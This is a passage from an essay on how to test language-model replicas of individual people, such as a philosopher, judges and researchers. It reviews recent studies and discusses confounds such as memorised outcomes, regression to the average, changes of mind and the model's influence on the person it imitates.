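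These twins were built from questionnaires, but an imitation of a philosopher has to be built from the philosopher's writings. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models a person's social media posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't consistently make the predictions more accurate. The models did best with people near the average and often placed people with extreme scores too close to the middle. But social media posts can be a poor guide to traits such as conscientiousness, and the models (GPT-4 and some smaller open ones) are old. Books that argue for explicit positions ought to reveal more about those positions than such posts reveal about personality.

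### Predicting one rater's verdicts

A philosopher spends more time judging arguments than rating her own personality, so a test of judgments is closer to her case than a personality questionnaire is. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 trained raters, who made 4,200 judgments in all on pairs of chatbot replies. In one task they chose the more helpful reply, and in another the less harmful one. They could also call the two equal. A language model saw up to eight of a rater's earlier judgments and predicted that rater's judgments on other pairs.

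The best overall set-up also gave the model transcripts of raters explaining their decisions aloud. It matched the rater on 58% of the harmlessness questions and 56% of the helpfulness questions, compared with 48% and 50% for the same model without any information about the rater. Agreement was also about three points higher on harmlessness and four on helpfulness when the examples came from the right rater rather than a different one, so the model was picking up something specific to that rater.

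A simpler program did about as well as PersonaJudge. It always gives the rater's most frequent verdict, without reading the replies. PersonaJudge scored 1.9 points lower than this program on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. He and colleagues report this comparison and call the individual signal genuine but modest.

They defend it by pointing to the questions on which a rater disagreed with the majority. A program that always predicts the majority verdict gets all of these wrong. PersonaJudge got about 36% right, which is only slightly better than the 33% expected from picking one of the three verdicts at random.

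The raters in the study didn't judge the same pairs twice, so we don't know how consistent their verdicts were. A score of 58% is close to the best anyone could expect if they would have repeated only 65% of their verdicts, but far short of it if they would have repeated 90%. The models were also well behind current ones (the best all-round set-up used Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and a newer model might beat the simple program.

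### Supreme Court justices and AI researchers

Judges and scientists leave a public record of their decisions, so a tester can score a model against work they have already done. The cleanest test uses only work written after the model's training cut-off, the date of the latest text in its training data. For a court, the tester would record the model's predictions at the start of a term and later compare them with the rulings.

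Zheng and colleagues came fairly close to testing judgment directly, though their test was not a clean one. They had models read a justice's past opinions and reduce them to a profile on the fourteen dimensions. A model then predicted the justice's answer to the central yes-or-no question in another case, using the facts and the profile but not the justice's name, so the task involved no imitation of style.

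Each of the 110 cases had one majority opinion and one dissent, which answered the question in opposite ways. A model given no information about the justice had to give the same answer for both, so it scored exactly 50%. With the justice's profile, the ten models averaged 61.7%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%. The profiles contained information about how the justices decide beyond their politics, since dropping the dimension closest to political ideology still left a gain of about ten points.

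However, the rulings were public before the models were released. Without a profile, the models gave the Court's actual answer 91% of the time, which suggests that they had memorized many of the outcomes. To answer as a dissenting justice did, they had to use the profile to depart from the Court's answer, and they were right only 41% of the time, compared with 83% for justices who wrote majority opinions. These results don't show how the models would do on cases that haven't been decided yet, where there is no outcome to memorize.

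Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026), in *JudgeMeNot*, fine-tuned separate models for individual judges who write in Hebrew and describe the results as indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges. The scores they report measure similarity in wording, style and meaning. These measures are useful, but a ruling for the tenant and a ruling for the landlord can share most of their sentences, so researchers would have to check separately how often the model finds for the same side as the judge.

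In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the papers of 217 AI researchers by topic and held back each researcher's most recent topic. The models received the older papers and had to reason about a problem from the held-back topic as the researcher would. A second language model then scored, from 1 to 5, how close the answer was in meaning to what the researcher had written.

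Reading the researcher's older papers didn't help the models arrive at the researcher's next idea. GPT-5.1 scored 3.64 with no information about the researcher and 3.62 with the papers, and the other three models in the main comparison also did slightly worse with them. The models did even worse with somebody else's papers, so they were using what they read.

Three senior doctoral students also read 100 of GPT-5.1's attempts. They judged that 51% simply imitated the researcher's earlier work, 38% tried but failed to capture the researcher's way of thinking, 2% succeeded, and the rest had no connection with the researcher. These judgments are also impressions, and the students agreed with each other only moderately. Some of the newer papers may have been in the models' training data, but that should have made the task easier, so it can't explain the poor results.

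The same study also tested fine-tuning, the method used to make DigiDan, on two small open models. Training a separate copy on each researcher's work hardly changed the scores for way of thinking. Training one copy on all the researchers' work brought its wording closer to the real papers, but most of those scores fell.

### From survey answers to a philosopher's arguments

Feld's replica will probably do better on questions about promises than a digital twin does on a new marketing study, because it has more useful material to work from. The survey respondents gave a model two hours of talk or 500 multiple-choice answers, while Feld has given hers thirty years of argument. Argument is more useful because it includes reasons. In PersonaJudge, adding the raters' spoken reasons to their verdicts raised average accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, while adding a record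 of their clicks lowered it.

However, PersonaJudge did worst with raters who often departed from the majority, and Di Cursi and colleagues' models did worst with people at the extremes. Philosophers make their names by departing from the majority. A model also gets credit on a survey for the many answers that most people share, whereas people consult a replica of Feld for the answers that are distinctively hers.

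*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) comes closest to a survey test on philosophers. Shi and Haupt had seven models answer 100 questions as each of 277 philosophers who had made their positions public. The models saw a profile with details such as specialism and place of doctorate, but none of the philosopher's writing. On a typical question, the real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' did.

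The models seem to have relied on what a specialist in each field would be expected to think. The project page for *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* gives the example of philosophers of biology, whom the models made, on average, 43 percentage points more likely than others to hold that a person is a biological organism. The real difference was 11 points and could have been chance. A model trained on Feld's books would have less need to guess from her job title. But her books don't discuss zoos, so on that topic the model may have only something like her job title to go on.

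The survey studies also compare only conclusions. None of the tests on ordinary people asked a model to defend an answer against an objection and then compared its reply with the person's. A replica could match Feld on every yes-or-no question about promises and still give up a premise Feld would keep when the critic brings up the monk. The studies are decent evidence about how well models predict short answers on unfamiliar topics, but weak evidence for or against their ability to reproduce a person's long arguments.

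### Changes of mind, influence and death

Even a well-run direct test measures the model's agreement with the person only at the time of the test. If Feld changes her mind about promises next spring, the model's agreement with her will fall even though the model hasn't changed. Repeating the whole test after a year would show this, if the tester scored the model against both sets of answers. Two weeks is too short. When Park and colleagues scored their models against a second set of answers, given two weeks after the first, the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

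Telling the model what has happened since may not be enough. Zhang and Ma gave their twins the date and the news from a particular stage of the COVID-19 pandemic, but accuracy changed by about half a percentage point or less for three of the four models. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes language models as primarily retrospective because they reflect the views in their training texts. It suggests retrieval and fine-tuning to shorten the delay, but both require Feld to have written down her new view.

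Judging by the justices' profiles, giving recent texts more weight helps little. When Zheng and colleagues gave older opinions less weight, the average gain rose only from 11.7 to 11.9 points. When they used only a justice's latest position on each dimension, the gain fell to 8.8. Most of what the justices had written years earlier was apparently still a good guide to them.

The model's answers may also influence the person's. Feld might read its answer about zoos, find it persuasive and adopt it, or dislike agreeing with a machine and look for reasons to differ. She therefore has to answer first. Getting an independent answer becomes harder with time, because if she consults her replica every week, it will already have influenced her opinions on the subjects they discuss. Agreement could then rise year after year without the model getting any better at predicting her.

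A tester can estimate this influence. Suppose Feld and the model disagreed on 40 questions. Before the second session, the tester shows her the model's answers to 20 of them, chosen at random. If she switches to the model's conclusion on seven of those and on three of the other 20, seeing the answers probably changed her mind on about four questions, though with numbers this small the difference could be luck. The tester should calculate the ceiling only from questions on which she hasn't seen the model's answer.

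If Feld is persuaded by a good argument, her new view is as much her own as the old one, but the model still didn't predict it. It's also easier to accept an answer than to come up with it, so asking Feld whether she could accept the model's answer will give a higher score than comparing that answer with what she wrote beforehand.

Finally, a thinker who has died can't answer new questions. Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool* describes a model that Kelly Truelove trained on the writings of the Roman poet and philosopher Lucretius and then questioned about thought experiments from a 2020 survey of philosophers. Its answers may well give historians ideas, but nobody can compare them with Lucretius's own.

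A living philosopher could prepare for these tests by answering a few hundred questions in private and sealing the answers. Whenever a new model of her appeared, her executors could open some of the answers and compare them with the model's. They would have to keep the rest out of every training set, and each answer could be used for only one fair test, or perhaps a few. The sealed answers couldn't cover anything that happened after she wrote them.
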